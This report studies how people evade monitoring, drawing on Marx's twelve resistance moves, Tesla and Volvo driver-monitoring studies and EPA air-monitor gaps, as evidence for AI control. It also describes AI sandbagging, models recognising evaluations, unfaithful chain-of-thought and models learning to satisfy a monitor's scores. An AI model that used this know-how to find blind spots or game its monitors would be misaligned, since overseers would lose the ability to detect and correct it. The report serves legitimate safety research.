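# How monitored agents learn to evade surveillance, and what that predicts for AI control

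## What do monitoring, evasion and AI control mean?

Monitoring means watching a person, an organisation or a machine when you may act on what you see. Shopkeepers use cameras, tax offices use audits, and employers use software that logs what staff do at their computers. Companies that build AI systems monitor them too, including some that can carry out long pieces of work with hardly any human involvement. People who are monitored often learn where the monitoring stops, and someone can alter an object so that image-recognition software misreads it.

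Researchers have measured how people adapt to being watched and how often altered objects fool cameras. Do these findings show how much we can rely on monitoring to control capable AI systems?

A *monitored agent* is a person, organisation or AI system being watched. A *monitor*, such as a store detective, a speed camera or a piece of software, watches the agent and reports or blocks actions the agent should not take.

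### Deterring, blocking and finding out afterwards

Monitoring can deter a violation, stop it while it is under way, or reveal it afterward. Each of these has different requirements.

*Deterrence* means that an agent doesn't commit a violation because it expects to be caught and to be worse off for it. It works entirely through the agent's expectations, so a dummy camera deters as well as a real one until people learn that it is fake. Blocking works whatever the agent expects. If a bank's software picks out a suspicious card payment in time, the bank can freeze it and stop the theft, even if the thief never thought about the software. Checking afterwards can be slower and more thorough, but the harm has already happened, so the value of detecting it depends a good deal on what can still be put right.

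In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) divide the supervision of AI systems in much the same way. They use "control" only for measures that prevent a failure before or while it happens, and "oversight" for detecting failures, repairing the damage and giving people a reason to prevent the next one. Banks use both against fraud, catching some of it as it happens and some later but still soon enough to reverse the transaction. When the damage can't be reversed, a late discovery may still push managers to take more care, keep the same failure from recurring and warn other firms. Manheim and Homewood do not think late discovery is enough for systems whose accidents could kill people.

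Some systems, such as a car's fuel injection, work too fast for any human to step in, so engineers have to build the limits in beforehand. Manheim and Homewood treat the ability to detect a failure as the precondition for all oversight, whichever job a monitor has. Deterrence can work for a while if the monitored agents wrongly believe they would be caught, but the monitor's other two jobs require actual detection.

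### One camera, four aisles

Suppose a shop has four aisles and one camera, which covers the first three. The cashier watches the screen for about one minute in five, at irregular times, and nobody keeps the recording.

*Coverage* is the share of times, places and kinds of behaviour that a monitor can observe. The shop's coverage is three quarters by floor space, but it may be lower by time if the camera goes off at closing while the cleaners are still in. Kinds of behaviour are the easiest to forget. The camera picks up a hand going into a coat, but it doesn't help catch a supplier who delivers nine boxes and bills for ten.

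*Detection probability* is the chance that the monitor notices a given violation. It is one in five for a quick theft in aisle two, because the assistant has to be looking, and zero for a theft in aisle four. If thefts are spread evenly across the shop, the average is ¾ × ⅕, or 15%.

That average applies only to thieves who do not know where the camera points. Once regular thieves work this out, they steal in aisle four, and the figure for them drops to zero even though the camera, the screen and the assistant have not changed. This is called *displacement*, the movement of unwanted behaviour to a time, place or form that is watched less. If the assistant were told to look twice as often, the average for uninformed thieves would double to 30%, but the figure for informed thieves would stay at zero.

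A *blind spot* is a time, place or kind of behaviour that the monitor systematically misses, such as aisle four. Moments when the assistant happens to look away do not count, because they are random and a thief cannot plan around them. But if the assistant cashed up at six every evening with the screen out of view, that time would be a blind spot.

### What counts as evasion

*Evasion* means changing what a monitor observes without correspondingly changing the behaviour the monitor is meant to limit. A thief who moves to an aisle the camera doesn't cover is evading it, but one who stops stealing is complying, even if resentfully.

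The sociologist Gary Marx (2009), in *A Tack in the Shoe and Taking Off the Shoe*, sorts the ways people resist surveillance into twelve "moves", several of which are evasion in this sense. People avoid surveillance by choosing places, times or means that it does not reach. They block it by making information inaccessible, or mask themselves, which adds deception about who or where they are. They distort it by altering the input, so that the reading is technically valid but the conclusion is wrong. Something similar can happen when the monitor is a vision system. In a *physical adversarial attack*, someone changes a real object so that the system misreads or misses it. *Transfer* means that an attack built against one model also works against another.

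Marx thinks people accept surveillance more often than they resist it, openly or covertly, whether out of willingness, resignation, ignorance or indifference. He also separates attitude from conduct. Someone who hates the cameras but obeys, because they fear the consequences or have no means to resist, is an intimidated conformist in his scheme, and still counts as compliant for the monitor's purposes.

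The definition doesn't cleanly separate evasion from compliance, because the same behaviour can be either, depending on what the monitoring is for. For example, a driver might brake for a speed camera and accelerate once past it. The driver has complied if the authorities put the camera there to protect a school crossing, but has evaded it if they wanted slower traffic along the whole road.

Open refusal differs from evasion in that the monitor knows about it. An employee who tells the boss "I won't take that drug test" hides only the result. One of Marx's own examples of refusal, an employee who ignores a rule to report a relationship with a colleague, is harder to classify. The employee is defying the rule, but the employer can't tell this from having nothing to report, so the effect on the monitor is the same as evasion.

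Anthropic draws the same distinction for AI in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic allows the model to decline a task without giving its reasons, as long as it is open about not helping, as a "transparent conscientious objector". Anthropic does not want the model to engage in *sandbagging*, which here means quietly delivering worse work while implying that it has done its best.

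Evasion also has to be distinguished from honest error. *Tax gaps* (2025), from the British tax authority HMRC, has separate headings for evasion, error, avoidance and failure to take reasonable care, among others. In its estimates for 2024–25, HMRC attributes 12% of the gap between the tax due and the tax collected to evasion, 16% to error and 35% to carelessness or negligence. The breakdown is rough, and HMRC describes it as illustrative. Carelessness, the largest of these three categories, lies on the border between error and evasion. A trader who never keeps receipts has not set out to deceive anybody, but may have noticed that the resulting mistakes tend to be in the trader's favour. An inspector who has only the tax return often cannot tell error from evasion.

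The question of intention is even harder for AI systems, and the definition of evasion deliberately excludes it. If developers train a model on a monitor's scores, the model may learn to produce whatever the monitor passes while its underlying behaviour stays the same. That counts as evasion whether or not the model has anything resembling a plan.

The word "evasion" also doesn't imply that an act is right or wrong. Many people evade surveillance for good reasons, such as encrypting private messages or covering their faces at a protest because they fear reprisals. Marx observes that some resistance to surveillance breaks moral and legal rules, and that some surveillance does too. He cites the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, the American civil rights organisation, which refused to give its membership lists to the state of Alabama, a refusal the Supreme Court upheld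 in 1958. The association refused openly, but a member who kept their membership secret would have had the same reasons.

### AI agents and the monitors that watch them

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *AI agent* for a system that pursues goals by carrying out complex tasks, adapting as it goes, using tools and acting on its surroundings, with little or no human oversight. The more familiar chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. If a company asks an agent to repair a fault in its booking software, the agent may read the code, change several files, run the tests, look at what failed and try again, perhaps for hours, and then write a short summary for the person who asked.

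In a job like that, a monitor can examine the agent's *actions*, which are the files it changed and the commands it ran, and its *outputs*, which here are the repaired code and the summary. Many current models also work through a problem in writing before they answer, and a monitor can read this *written reasoning*, or chain of thought. It does not always show how the model reached its answer. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, point to models that gave a logical argument for an answer they had taken from a hint. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) adds a further source, the model's neural activations, which are the numbers passing through the network as it computes.

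Software, other AI models and people all do some of the monitoring. The simpler tools are filters that check text for forbidden content, logs that record events and detectors that flag anything unusual. A second language model can read an agent's whole record and judge whether something is wrong with it, and developers increasingly use AI for such oversight inside their own companies. People can weigh cases that nobody foresaw. But Bengio and colleagues note that decisions often come too fast for them, and that human reviewers tend to trust automated systems more than they should, which is known as automation bias.

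When a monitor raises an alarm, the system's operator can block the agent by filtering its output or shutting it down, or log the event to investigate later. Deterrence differs from both because it only works if the agent expects to be caught and to lose something as a result, and it is far from obvious what a language model has to lose.

The terms from the shop example apply well enough to AI. If a monitor reads only the agent's closing summary, everything the summary leaves out is in its blind spot. *Monitorability* is the extent to which a monitor can catch an AI system when it does something undesirable. OpenAI measures it by how well a monitor can predict some property of the agent's behaviour, which may be misconduct or something harmless, such as whether the agent relied on a hint. A more capable monitor raises monitorability, and so does an agent whose reasoning is easier to follow,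 just as the same camera works better in a shop with low shelves.

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested, much as restaurant staff might recognise a health inspector. Casper and Mindermann report that models can now often tell when they are being tested, which makes the results harder to trust.

### AI control and alignment

"Control" has no settled meaning in this field. Casper and Mindermann define it as monitoring a system after it is created and intervening where needed, so that it behaves as desired. Bengio and colleagues define it as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including the ability to halt it. Manheim and Homewood include limits that designers set in advance but exclude review after the fact. This report uses the narrower term *AI control* to mean limiting the harm an AI system can do through monitoring and restrictions,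 without assuming that its aims are good. A typical restriction is *sandboxing*, which confines an agent so that it cannot, for example, post to the internet or edit a computer's files.

*Alignment* is the attempt to give the system good aims from the start. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Anthropic uses its constitution for alignment, as part of the training that shapes how the model behaves. In the preface, the company acknowledges that training is difficult and that the model may not always live up to the document.

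Control is meant to cover that shortfall. OpenAI argues that if alignment cannot be fully solved, control methods that keep working as models improve will matter a great deal for deploying them safely. Similarly, a bank tries to hire honest cashiers but still counts the tills. Counting catches honest mistakes, but the real test is whether it catches a cashier who means to steal and knows how the counting works. Because control assumes nothing about an AI system's aims, it also has to work against a system that means to do harm and knows how it is monitored.

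## How do people evade surveillance, and how do they learn to?

Marx drew his twelve moves from cases of people trying to beat drug tests, lie detectors, speed traps and monitoring at work. He listed eleven in 2003 and later added "explaining and contesting". He thinks the list can stay short because surveillance situations resemble one another, even when the equipment and setting have little in common.

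The moves Marx describes rely on three things: gaps in coverage, false signals, and the people who run the monitor. He does not group the moves himself, but the workplace examples in the table are his.

| Relies on | Move | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps in coverage | Discovering | Finds out whether anyone is watching, where and how | Using a bug detector |
| | Avoiding | Picks places, times or means that the monitor does not reach | Choosing an employer that does not monitor electronic messages |
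| | Piggybacking | Goes in with someone or something that qualifies | Following a colleague with a pass into a restricted building |
| | Blocking | Makes information inaccessible | Encrypting messages |
| | Breaking | Puts the device or test out of action | Spoiling a urine sample |
| False signals | Switching | Passes off a genuine result as belonging to someone else | Handing in another person's urine sample |
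| | Distorting | Alters the input so that a valid reading leads to a wrong conclusion | Holding down computer keys to look busy |
| | Masking | Hides the real information and supplies a false identity or location | Using another person's login |
| The people who run the monitor | Cooperating | Colludes with one of them | Getting a supervisor's warning of a drug test |
| | Explaining and contesting | Gives an innocent account of a bad result, or disputes it | Blaming marijuana in the brownies |
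| | Refusing | Ignores the monitoring and the rule behind it | Not reporting an office relationship |
| | Counter-surveillance | Turns the same tools on the watchers | Recording a supervisor's harassing remarks |

Discovering surveillance doesn't change what the monitor sees, but it makes avoiding possible. A thief has to learn where a shop's camera points before he can steal out of its view. Piggybacking works when a door checks one pass but doesn't count the people coming through. Blocking and breaking create new gaps, which is riskier because the watcher can often tell that something is missing. An employer who cannot read an encrypted message can usually still see that somebody sent one. Marx adds that people can break a system by flooding it. During a Republican National Committee meeting in New York, protesters sent thousands of text messages, and the police did not have enough staff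 to respond to their content immediately.

A false signal is harder to notice because the monitor gets a reading that looks normal. When an employee holds down a key, the software correctly counts the keystrokes.

The remaining moves depend on the people who read the results and decide what to do about them. Marx points out that watchers vary too. Some believe in the job, some do it only because they need the work, and some secretly help the people they are supposed to catch. A better camera doesn't stop a supervisor from giving advance warning. Refusal also depends on the watcher, because it succeeds only if nobody enforces the rule. So does counter-surveillance, because it gives the person being watched something to use against the watcher.

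### Why an advantage rarely lasts

Marx's article takes its title from a trick for beating the lie detector, which was to step on a tack hidden in a shoe. Examiners responded by having people take their shoes off. They also put sensors in the chair to detect other physical tricks, and the main handbook on beating the test then changed its advice. Drug testers began to take the temperature of urine samples, and firms that sold ways to beat the test promised to keep their products up to date. Marijuana growers in American national parks responded to aerial surveillance by switching to shorter plants that grow well in the shade.

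Marx gives several reasons for this pattern. A machine has a limited set of programmed responses, and its designers cannot foresee everything people will try. Nobody can watch everyone all the time, and if watchers keep to a routine, people can study it. New controls also create a market for products that defeat them. Watchers have limited money, competing aims and staff who can be compromised.

But watchers adapt too. Marx lists four main responses: better technology, uncertainty about when and where they will look, several methods at once, and new rules and penalties. Some of these make more difference than others. In 2008 cycling's governing body and the World Anti-Doping Agency adopted a "biological passport", which compares a rider's test results with a baseline from that rider's earlier results. Testers can therefore notice that something is wrong without first identifying each new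 drug.

People can be punished even if they only give advice. The law professor Jonathan Turley described one such case, involving lie detectors, in *Federal court sentenced man to eight months in jail for advising people* (2013) and objected to the prosecution's chilling effect.

Marx says only that surveillance advantages "may be" short-lived, and he says the same of advantages gained by the people under surveillance, so the pattern does not favour evaders in the long run. People who resist do not necessarily succeed, and authorities may even tolerate some resistance. Often people cannot resist, or would lose far more by resisting than they would gain. Marx also warns against generalising too broadly across tools as different as video cameras and drug tests, and asks researchers to measure how common each response is.

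His own evidence cannot settle that, because a collection of examples can show that a move occurs, but not how often people try it or how often it works. The collection probably also overrepresents clever successes, which people talk about, and failures that somebody caught.

In a later chapter, *The uncertainty principle*, Marx and Guzik restate the general point that control often escapes the people who design and promote the technology for it. They also separate "hard" measures, such as a high wall topped with broken glass, from "soft" ones, such as a low hedge. This is much like the difference between blocking and deterrence, and what people learn about a monitor matters most for soft measures.

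### Fourteen drivers and a steering wheel

Most of Marx's cases concern people who already know a trick. To see how people learn one, researchers have to start with beginners. Two teams from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied drivers who were new to partly automated cars. Such a car keeps to its lane and a set speed on its own, but the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over, and the car monitors whether they do.

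Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 drivers with no experience of partial automation. Twelve were men, and the average age was 39. After an hour and a half of training, each driver used a 2020 Tesla Model 3 as a personal car for a month. The researchers' own cameras recorded the driver's face, the driver's seat, the car's display and the road ahead. Annotators went through the video around each reminder frame by frame, noting where the driver's hands and eyes were and what else the driver was doing.

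Tesla's Autopilot monitored these drivers through a sensor that measured turning force on the steering wheel. When the force was too small for too long, a grey icon of two hands on a wheel appeared on the central display, with a flashing blue light and an instruction to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver did nothing for about 15 seconds, the icon usually turned red and the car beeped. In the last stage, the car gave a continuous tone, slowed down and made Autopilot unavailable for the rest of the trip, which the researchers call a lockout. Before that, the driver could stop the sequence by nudging the wheel or turning a dial on it.

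The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 reminders over 1,233 trips. About 98% of the reminders went no further than the grey icon. The other 72 escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout. One driver had 12 of the lockouts, and three others had the remaining four.

Between the first and fourth weeks, first-stage reminders rose by 26%, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while escalated reminders fell by 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5 per 1,000 miles. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to four, two and one in the next three weeks.

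The drivers set off more of the mild reminders and fewer of the serious ones. If they had learned to pay attention, both rates should have fallen. Mueller and colleagues had suggested that the pattern they showed would appear if drivers learned how long they could look away before the car did something unpleasant.

The video supports that explanation. Around first-stage reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first. The share of time drivers spent looking away from both the road and the display rose by 9 points, as did the share they spent on things unrelated to driving, such as phones and food. In both weeks, drivers whose hands were off the wheel when a reminder began took about 2.8 seconds to put one back. But those who let go again after the reminder stopped did so about a second sooner in the fourth week than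 in the first. In *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), IIHS president David Harkey says that people do what the system trains them to do, even if they learn that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

Autopilot treated turning force on the steering wheel as a sign that the driver's hands were on it, and hands on the wheel as a sign of attention. Neither inference was reliable. In 52% of the first-stage reminders with usable video, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it with enough force, so even careful drivers had to learn to nudge the wheel. The reminders also drew drivers' eyes to the display. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before a first-stage reminder and 56% of the time during it.

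The rise in mild reminders probably did not come from careful drivers who kept setting off false alarms, because the share of reminders that began with a hand on the wheel fell from 80% in the first week to 43% in the fourth.

A driver who nudges the wheel and keeps eating is evading the monitor. The monitoring still made long lapses rarer, and IIHS notes that the odds of a crash rise with the length of a lapse. It adds that short lapses can become so frequent that the moments of attention between them do little good. Mueller and colleagues did not measure the effect on safety, so nobody knows whether the drop in long lapses mattered more than the frequent short ones.

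The lockouts are harder to interpret. Three of the four drivers who got one tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, in two cases within two seconds. The researchers think some drivers did not see or understand the message, though defiance is also possible. In eight of the nine lockouts for which the video showed the driver's hands, at least one hand was on the wheel when the first reminder appeared. Some of these drivers may not have worked out what the sensor required, or may have thought they were already doing it.

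The study had only 14 participants and no control group driving without reminders. The researchers could not separate learning about Autopilot from getting used to a new car, and after a month they could not tell whether habits had settled. They coded behaviour only around the reminders, not over whole trips, and lacked usable gaze data for about a third of the first-stage reminders and more than half of the escalated ones. The reminder counts are more reliable because they do not depend on that coding, but the 64% fall in escalations is based on only 72 events, with a 95% confidence interval of 23% to 83%. The cars ran software from 2021 and 2022, when Autopilot did not yet use the driver-facing camera to check attention.

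### Three groups of Volvo drivers

The companion study, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), recorded the same people driving with and without automation, which the Tesla study did not. Twenty-nine volunteers in the Boston area each borrowed a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. Volvo's system, Pilot Assist, also used a sensor in the steering wheel to check for the driver's hands.

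During the project, Volvo's dealers installed two software updates that the researchers had not asked for. After the first, in June 2017, the automatic steering cut out less often. The second, in July 2018, made the reminders more insistent, with an icon that turned from amber to red and increasingly urgent tones. Reagan and colleagues therefore grouped the drivers by the software they had used. The table shows the share of motorway driving time each group spent on tasks that occupy the hands and eyes, such as using a phone, eating or grooming.

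| Drivers | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | No automation, weeks 1–2 | No automation, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either update (10) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| Between the updates (10) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| After both updates (9) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

At first, the drivers with the older software were more careful with Pilot Assist than without it, but by the end they were less careful. That looks like growing trust, or complacency. The drivers who had both updates were distracted about a third of the time from the start, and that share barely changed.

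The updates may not explain the differences, because the groups also differed in several other ways. For the last group, the researchers had changed their recruitment criteria and put more emphasis in training on the benefits of the automation. These drivers also spent 74 hours on motorways, compared with 36 and 29 hours for the other groups. Ian Reagan told IIHS that the team could not say whether the differences came from the software. Some of the figures also rest on very little data. The 24.7% comes from about 36 minutes of driving with Pilot Assist, shared among ten people.

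One detail does resemble the Tesla result. Drivers who got the more insistent reminders had both hands off the wheel for only about 2% of their time with Pilot Assist in the second fortnight, and for around four seconds at a stretch. Drivers with the original software let go for 11 seconds at a stretch in the same period. Volvo's representatives thought the shorter spells were what the updates should produce. Yet the drivers with the shorter spells were also the most distracted. The reminders may have changed what drivers did with their hands without making them more attentive, although the groups differed in ways that allow other explanations.

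### Could better rules teach better habits?

Mueller and colleagues regard learning as neither good nor bad in itself. In their view, if people can pick up a system's rules within weeks, designers should be able to teach safer habits by writing better rules. They suggest that reminders could start earlier and escalate faster, leaving drivers less time to do something else. The car's response could also depend on how often the driver has set off reminders on the trip, how far those reminders escalated and what the driver did afterwards, so that the tenth lapse would bring a stronger response than the first. They say these ideas need testing.

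The fall in escalations is decent evidence for the first half of this view, that drivers learned to avoid the stages that interrupted them. The fall in lockouts also supports this, although it comes mostly from one driver.

The second half depends on whether a car can measure something closer to attention than turning force is. A camera that follows the driver's eyes would probably do better, but it would still only infer attention, because, as Mueller and colleagues point out, no technology on the market can tell what a driver is thinking. Drivers would learn the new rule too, so its value depends on how attentive they would have to be to satisfy it.

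### What makes a monitor easy to learn

The drivers' behaviour changed noticeably after the first week. Repeated encounters with the monitor, quick feedback, fairly stable rules and minor consequences for mistakes probably helped them learn so fast. Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so we can't tell from them how much each one contributes.

The drivers had a lot of practice. They each set off an average of 276 reminders in a month, although the number varied greatly between drivers. They also got quick, clear feedback. A typical first-stage reminder lasted about three seconds, and the icon disappeared when the driver did something the system accepted, so drivers could tell what had worked.

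The timing was regular enough to learn, too. The grey icon almost never stayed up for more than 15 seconds before the next stage. Atwood, Guo and Blanco, whom Mueller and colleagues cite, found that people develop an internal timer for such reminders after fairly brief exposure. But Autopilot sometimes escalated early, and three times it went straight from the grey icon to a lockout.

In a separate survey that Mueller and colleagues cite, regular users of partial automation found reminders only mildly annoying and lockouts far more unpleasant. A driver could therefore find the limit by slightly exceeding it, a few hundred times if necessary, with only mild annoyance each time.

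By contrast, a taxpayer who is audited once in twenty years, hears the result months later and never finds out what prompted the audit has almost nothing to learn from, and a wrong guess could be expensive. Marx's four replies can be read as ways to make evasion harder to learn. Random checks remove the fixed rule, and penalties make mistakes more serious. Using several methods at once makes feedback less reliable, because someone who has beaten one test may not know there was another. Better technology can change the rule after people have learned it, though they may then learn the new one. A later section uses the same four conditions to ask how readily AI systems could learn a monitor's limits.

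### Learning from rulebooks and from other people

People can also learn a monitor's limits without testing them. Sometimes the authorities publish the rule, as American regulators do with the sampling days of some air monitors. Autopilot's reminder stated the required response. Openness is useful because drivers cannot follow an instruction they haven't been given, and a secret rule is hard to challenge when it is unfair. But a published rule also shows people the least they can do to satisfy the monitor.

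People also learn to evade surveillance from other people. Moore and Haggerty, in *Bring it on Home* (2001), studied the drug tests that companies sell to parents for use on their teenage children. As the market for these tests grew, so did the supply of products and tactics for beating them. Mueller and colleagues mention the many videos on social media of drivers who have stopped paying attention while the car steers. Reagan and colleagues cite interviews in which some Tesla owners described defeating the sensors altogether. On a smaller scale, Marx's supervisor helps staff evade a drug test by warning them about it.

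Rare checks and heavy penalties protect a monitor less when people share what they learn. One person may need many attempts to find a blind spot, and may be punished severely for some of them, but everyone who hears about it can use it without repeating those attempts. This helps explain why governments try to keep their surveillance methods secret, and why some American states ban products for falsifying drug tests.

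People who learn evasion second-hand cannot easily check what they are told. The advice may be wrong, or may have stopped working when the watchers changed their procedure, and someone who has never faced the test will find out only by taking it. The watchers also read the same handbooks. When Marx was writing, the US Department of Defense ran a 40-hour course that taught lie-detector examiners how to deter, detect and prevent the tricks people had learned.

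## What happens when monitoring is predictable or incomplete?

Drivers new to Tesla's Autopilot found its limits by trial and error, but polluters near many American air monitors could look up which days the monitors would take samples. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a yearly calendar for its part-time monitors from at least 2001 until December 2024.

### One day in six

The monitors measure particulate matter, the fine particles in the air that harm the heart and lungs. Many collect the particles on filters, which a technician has to fetch and a laboratory has to weigh. EPA estimated in 1993 that running such a site cost about $41,000 a year if it sampled every day and $21,000 if it sampled one day in six. Between 2001 and 2013, about 42% of particle monitors ran one day in six, a third ran one day in three, and 22% ran daily.

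The readings determine whether a county meets the national limits. If it doesn't, its factories face more inspections, larger fines and stricter rules for new plants, and EPA can eventually block highway projects there. Factories and local governments therefore both gain from clean air on sampling days, and the monitor records nothing on other days.

In *Unwatched Pollution*, the economist Eric Zou (2021) used a NASA satellite to estimate particle pollution on those other days. The satellite passes over at about 10:30 each morning, whether or not the monitor below is running, and estimates particle levels in squares of 10 by 10 kilometres from how the particles scatter and absorb sunlight. Zou compared days when the monitors were sampling with days when they were not, at 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013.

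The six-day cycle makes this a good natural experiment because hardly anything else that affects air quality repeats every six days. Traffic and factory work follow a seven-day week, so sampling falls on each day of the week equally often.

The satellite detected 1.6% less particle pollution on sampling days, about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. Pollution levels did not differ significantly among the unmonitored days.

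Zou also checked places where no gap should appear if people were avoiding the monitors. He found none around sites that ran every day, and none around more than 800 monitors for other toxic pollutants, which mostly follow the six-day calendar but are not used to enforce a legal limit. He then looked at 490 one-day-in-six sites that closed for good. The gap around them was about 2.1% while they were running and disappeared after they closed, even though the six-day calendar continued. Together, these results are hard to explain unless people were avoiding the monitors.

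The average gap of 1.6% would hardly matter for most counties, but the gap exceeded 7% when a county's fine-particle level in the previous month had been above 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the annual limit at the time. It was close to zero when the air had recently been good. If the larger gap lasted all year, it could hide a violation in a county near the limit. For example, if a monitor averaged 14.5 on its sampling days and the air was 7% worse on the other five days of each six-day cycle, the true average would be about 15.3. Zou did not find that the larger gap lasted all year.

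Polluters do not seem to have moved their emissions from sampling days to other days. When monitoring sites closed, pollution rose on what had been sampling days and hardly changed on the rest. Zou concludes that people held emissions down briefly when the monitor was on and otherwise carried on as normal. The monitoring made the air slightly cleaner one day in six, but it also made the other five days look cleaner to regulators than they were.

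#### Who was responding to the calendar?

A single factory has little reason to cut output to improve a county-wide reading, especially if it has many neighbours, and factories don't usually have last month's readings. Local governments have those readings and also bear some of the consequences when a county fails.

Local governments that forecast bad air can issue public warnings asking people to drive less and save energy, and they have some discretion over when to do so. Zou found that in 346 cities and other areas from 2004 to 2013, a warning was 10% more likely to start on a sampling day than on another day. Because warnings are rare, this amounts to only about 100 extra warnings out of 6,232. That is far too few to produce the national gap, so most of the gap must have another cause. Zou suggests that governments may also have coordinated with industry, but he had no direct evidence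 of it.

Counties with a lot of wood-product manufacturing were more likely to have large gaps. Wood plants run at about 60% of capacity, so they can put off some work for a day, but doing so would be very expensive for a coal power station that runs around the clock. This suggests that even an agent with a strong reason to evade a monitor won't do so if changing its behaviour for a day costs too much.

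At sites that sampled one day in three, the gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant. Sampling twice as often may therefore remove most of the problem, although Zou still found a response at such sites when they were far from any daily monitor.

### Switching off the monitor

Daily monitors have no scheduled gaps, but the state and local agencies that run them can create some, and the readings can bring penalties on an agency's own area. Agencies are generally allowed to miss up to a quarter of the required readings in each three-month period. EPA usually ignores the missing days when it judges compliance, in effect assuming that the air was no different on those days.

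In September 2013, officials closed two of the three toll lanes leading from Fort Lee, New Jersey, to the George Washington Bridge as political revenge, causing five days of traffic jams. A fine-particle monitor on the roof of a firehouse in nearby Jersey City stopped recording three days before the lanes closed and stayed off for 13 days, its longest gap since the state had installed it. The EPA investigated and blamed an equipment fault.

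*What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) examines whether the same monitor tended to lose data whenever officials expected bad air, rather than trying to settle what happened that week. It uses the city's pollution warnings to identify when officials expected bad air. Across 21 warnings, the monitor was less likely to be recording in the week surrounding a warning than at other times, when it captured 88% of its scheduled days. On the day of the warning and the day before, the rate fell by almost 29 percentage points, or about a third.

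Mu and colleagues checked whether this could be chance by picking 21 random warning dates for the monitor and repeating the calculation, 5,000 times in all. Only 1.4% of the random sets produced a change as large as the real one. They then ran the test on 1,359 daily monitors for six pollutants in 167 counties and flagged 11.7% of the monitors.

Chance alone would flag about 5% of monitors, so the list must include many with nothing wrong. But the excess over 5% came from monitors that recorded less data around warnings, not more. Fourteen metropolitan areas had 60% of the flagged monitors. The test flagged 23 of 86 monitors in Phoenix but very few of the many in Chicago and Philadelphia. Monitors in counties that broke the federal limits were more likely to be flagged. On average, unflagged monitors showed no change around warnings, so the data loss looks like a local practice rather than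 a national one. The journal version, which Mu and colleagues published in 2026, also reports clusters in 14 areas.

When Mu and colleagues described their results to EPA staff, the staff suggested that local agencies might take monitors offline for maintenance so that they would be ready for the coming pollution. But the Jersey City monitor was most often off on the day of the warning and the day before it. If this was maintenance, it was badly timed, because it made the monitor miss the pollution it was being prepared to measure.

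Still, the pattern can't show what anybody intended, and Mu and colleagues have no testimony or internal documents. The effect on the record is easier to establish. They used readings from nearby monitors to estimate that the flagged fine-particle monitors would have recorded levels above 15 micrograms on about 23% of their missing days, and above the daily limit of 35 on 2.7%. Rules that penalise missing data would remove the advantage of these gaps, whatever the motive.

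### What the Inspector General found

Zou's study prompted the EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, to do its own analysis. *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) compared air quality when monitoring sites were on and off, covering 1,187 sites from 2014 to 2020. It used a computer model that estimates fine-particle levels for each square kilometre from satellite data, weather and monitor readings.

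The results do not match Zou's. His are in the first column below, and the Inspector General's are in the second.

| Site's schedule | Satellite data, 2001–2013 | Modelled data, 2014–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| One day in six | 1.6% more pollution on unmonitored days | Inconclusive |
| One day in three | Less than 0.3% more, not significant | About 9% more when the site was off |
| Daily | No gap between the calendar's on-days and off-days | About 4% more when the site was off |

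The figures for daily sites measure different things. Zou found that the six-day calendar made no difference near monitors that ran continuously. The Inspector General looked at days when such monitors were not running, which is closer to what Mu and colleagues studied.

The figures for monitors that run one day in three are harder to reconcile, because the periods and methods differ. Zou's result hardly changed when he controlled for weather, season and location, and he also tested it where nobody had a reason to evade. The Inspector General's national analysis considered only whether the site was on, which explained at most about half a percent of the variation in air quality. It also included wildfires and similar events, which EPA excludes when it judges whether an area complies. The model is also not a fully independent check, because it was partly built from the monitors' own readings.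 If it has less information on days when a monitor is off, its estimates for those days could be biased. Zou's satellite data don't have that problem, so his estimate deserves more weight.

The Inspector General also analyzed 877 sites individually. Of the 423 that ran intermittently at some point, 151 (35.7%) had significantly worse air when they were off, while 17 had worse air when they were on. Random noise alone should have made those two counts about equal. Daily sites showed no such imbalance, with 22 worse when off and 24 worse when on. Across both groups, 173 sites had worse air when off, and 31 of those met the current limit but would have exceeded it if the estimated gap had been included.

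The Inspector General found no improper use of the codes that agencies enter to explain missing readings, and states that the results do not indicate malicious behaviour at any specific site. Paul Bergstrand, an assistant inspector general, repeated the latter point in a January 2026 Federal News Network interview, *Does your air quality data tell the whole story?*, and added that missing data could be completely normal. Industry representatives had told EPA that planning production around the monitors would not be economical for plants. EPA disputed the findings and said its own analyses did not support them, but did not share those analyses with the Inspector General.

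The evaluation does describe one allegation about a particular company. Texas gave the company readings from a nearby air monitor every five minutes, and a national media organisation reported that the company used them to adjust its emissions. Oklahoma had given one of the company's plants the same access, but withdrew it after receiving a similar allegation. A plant with live readings would not need to know the monitoring schedule to time its emissions.

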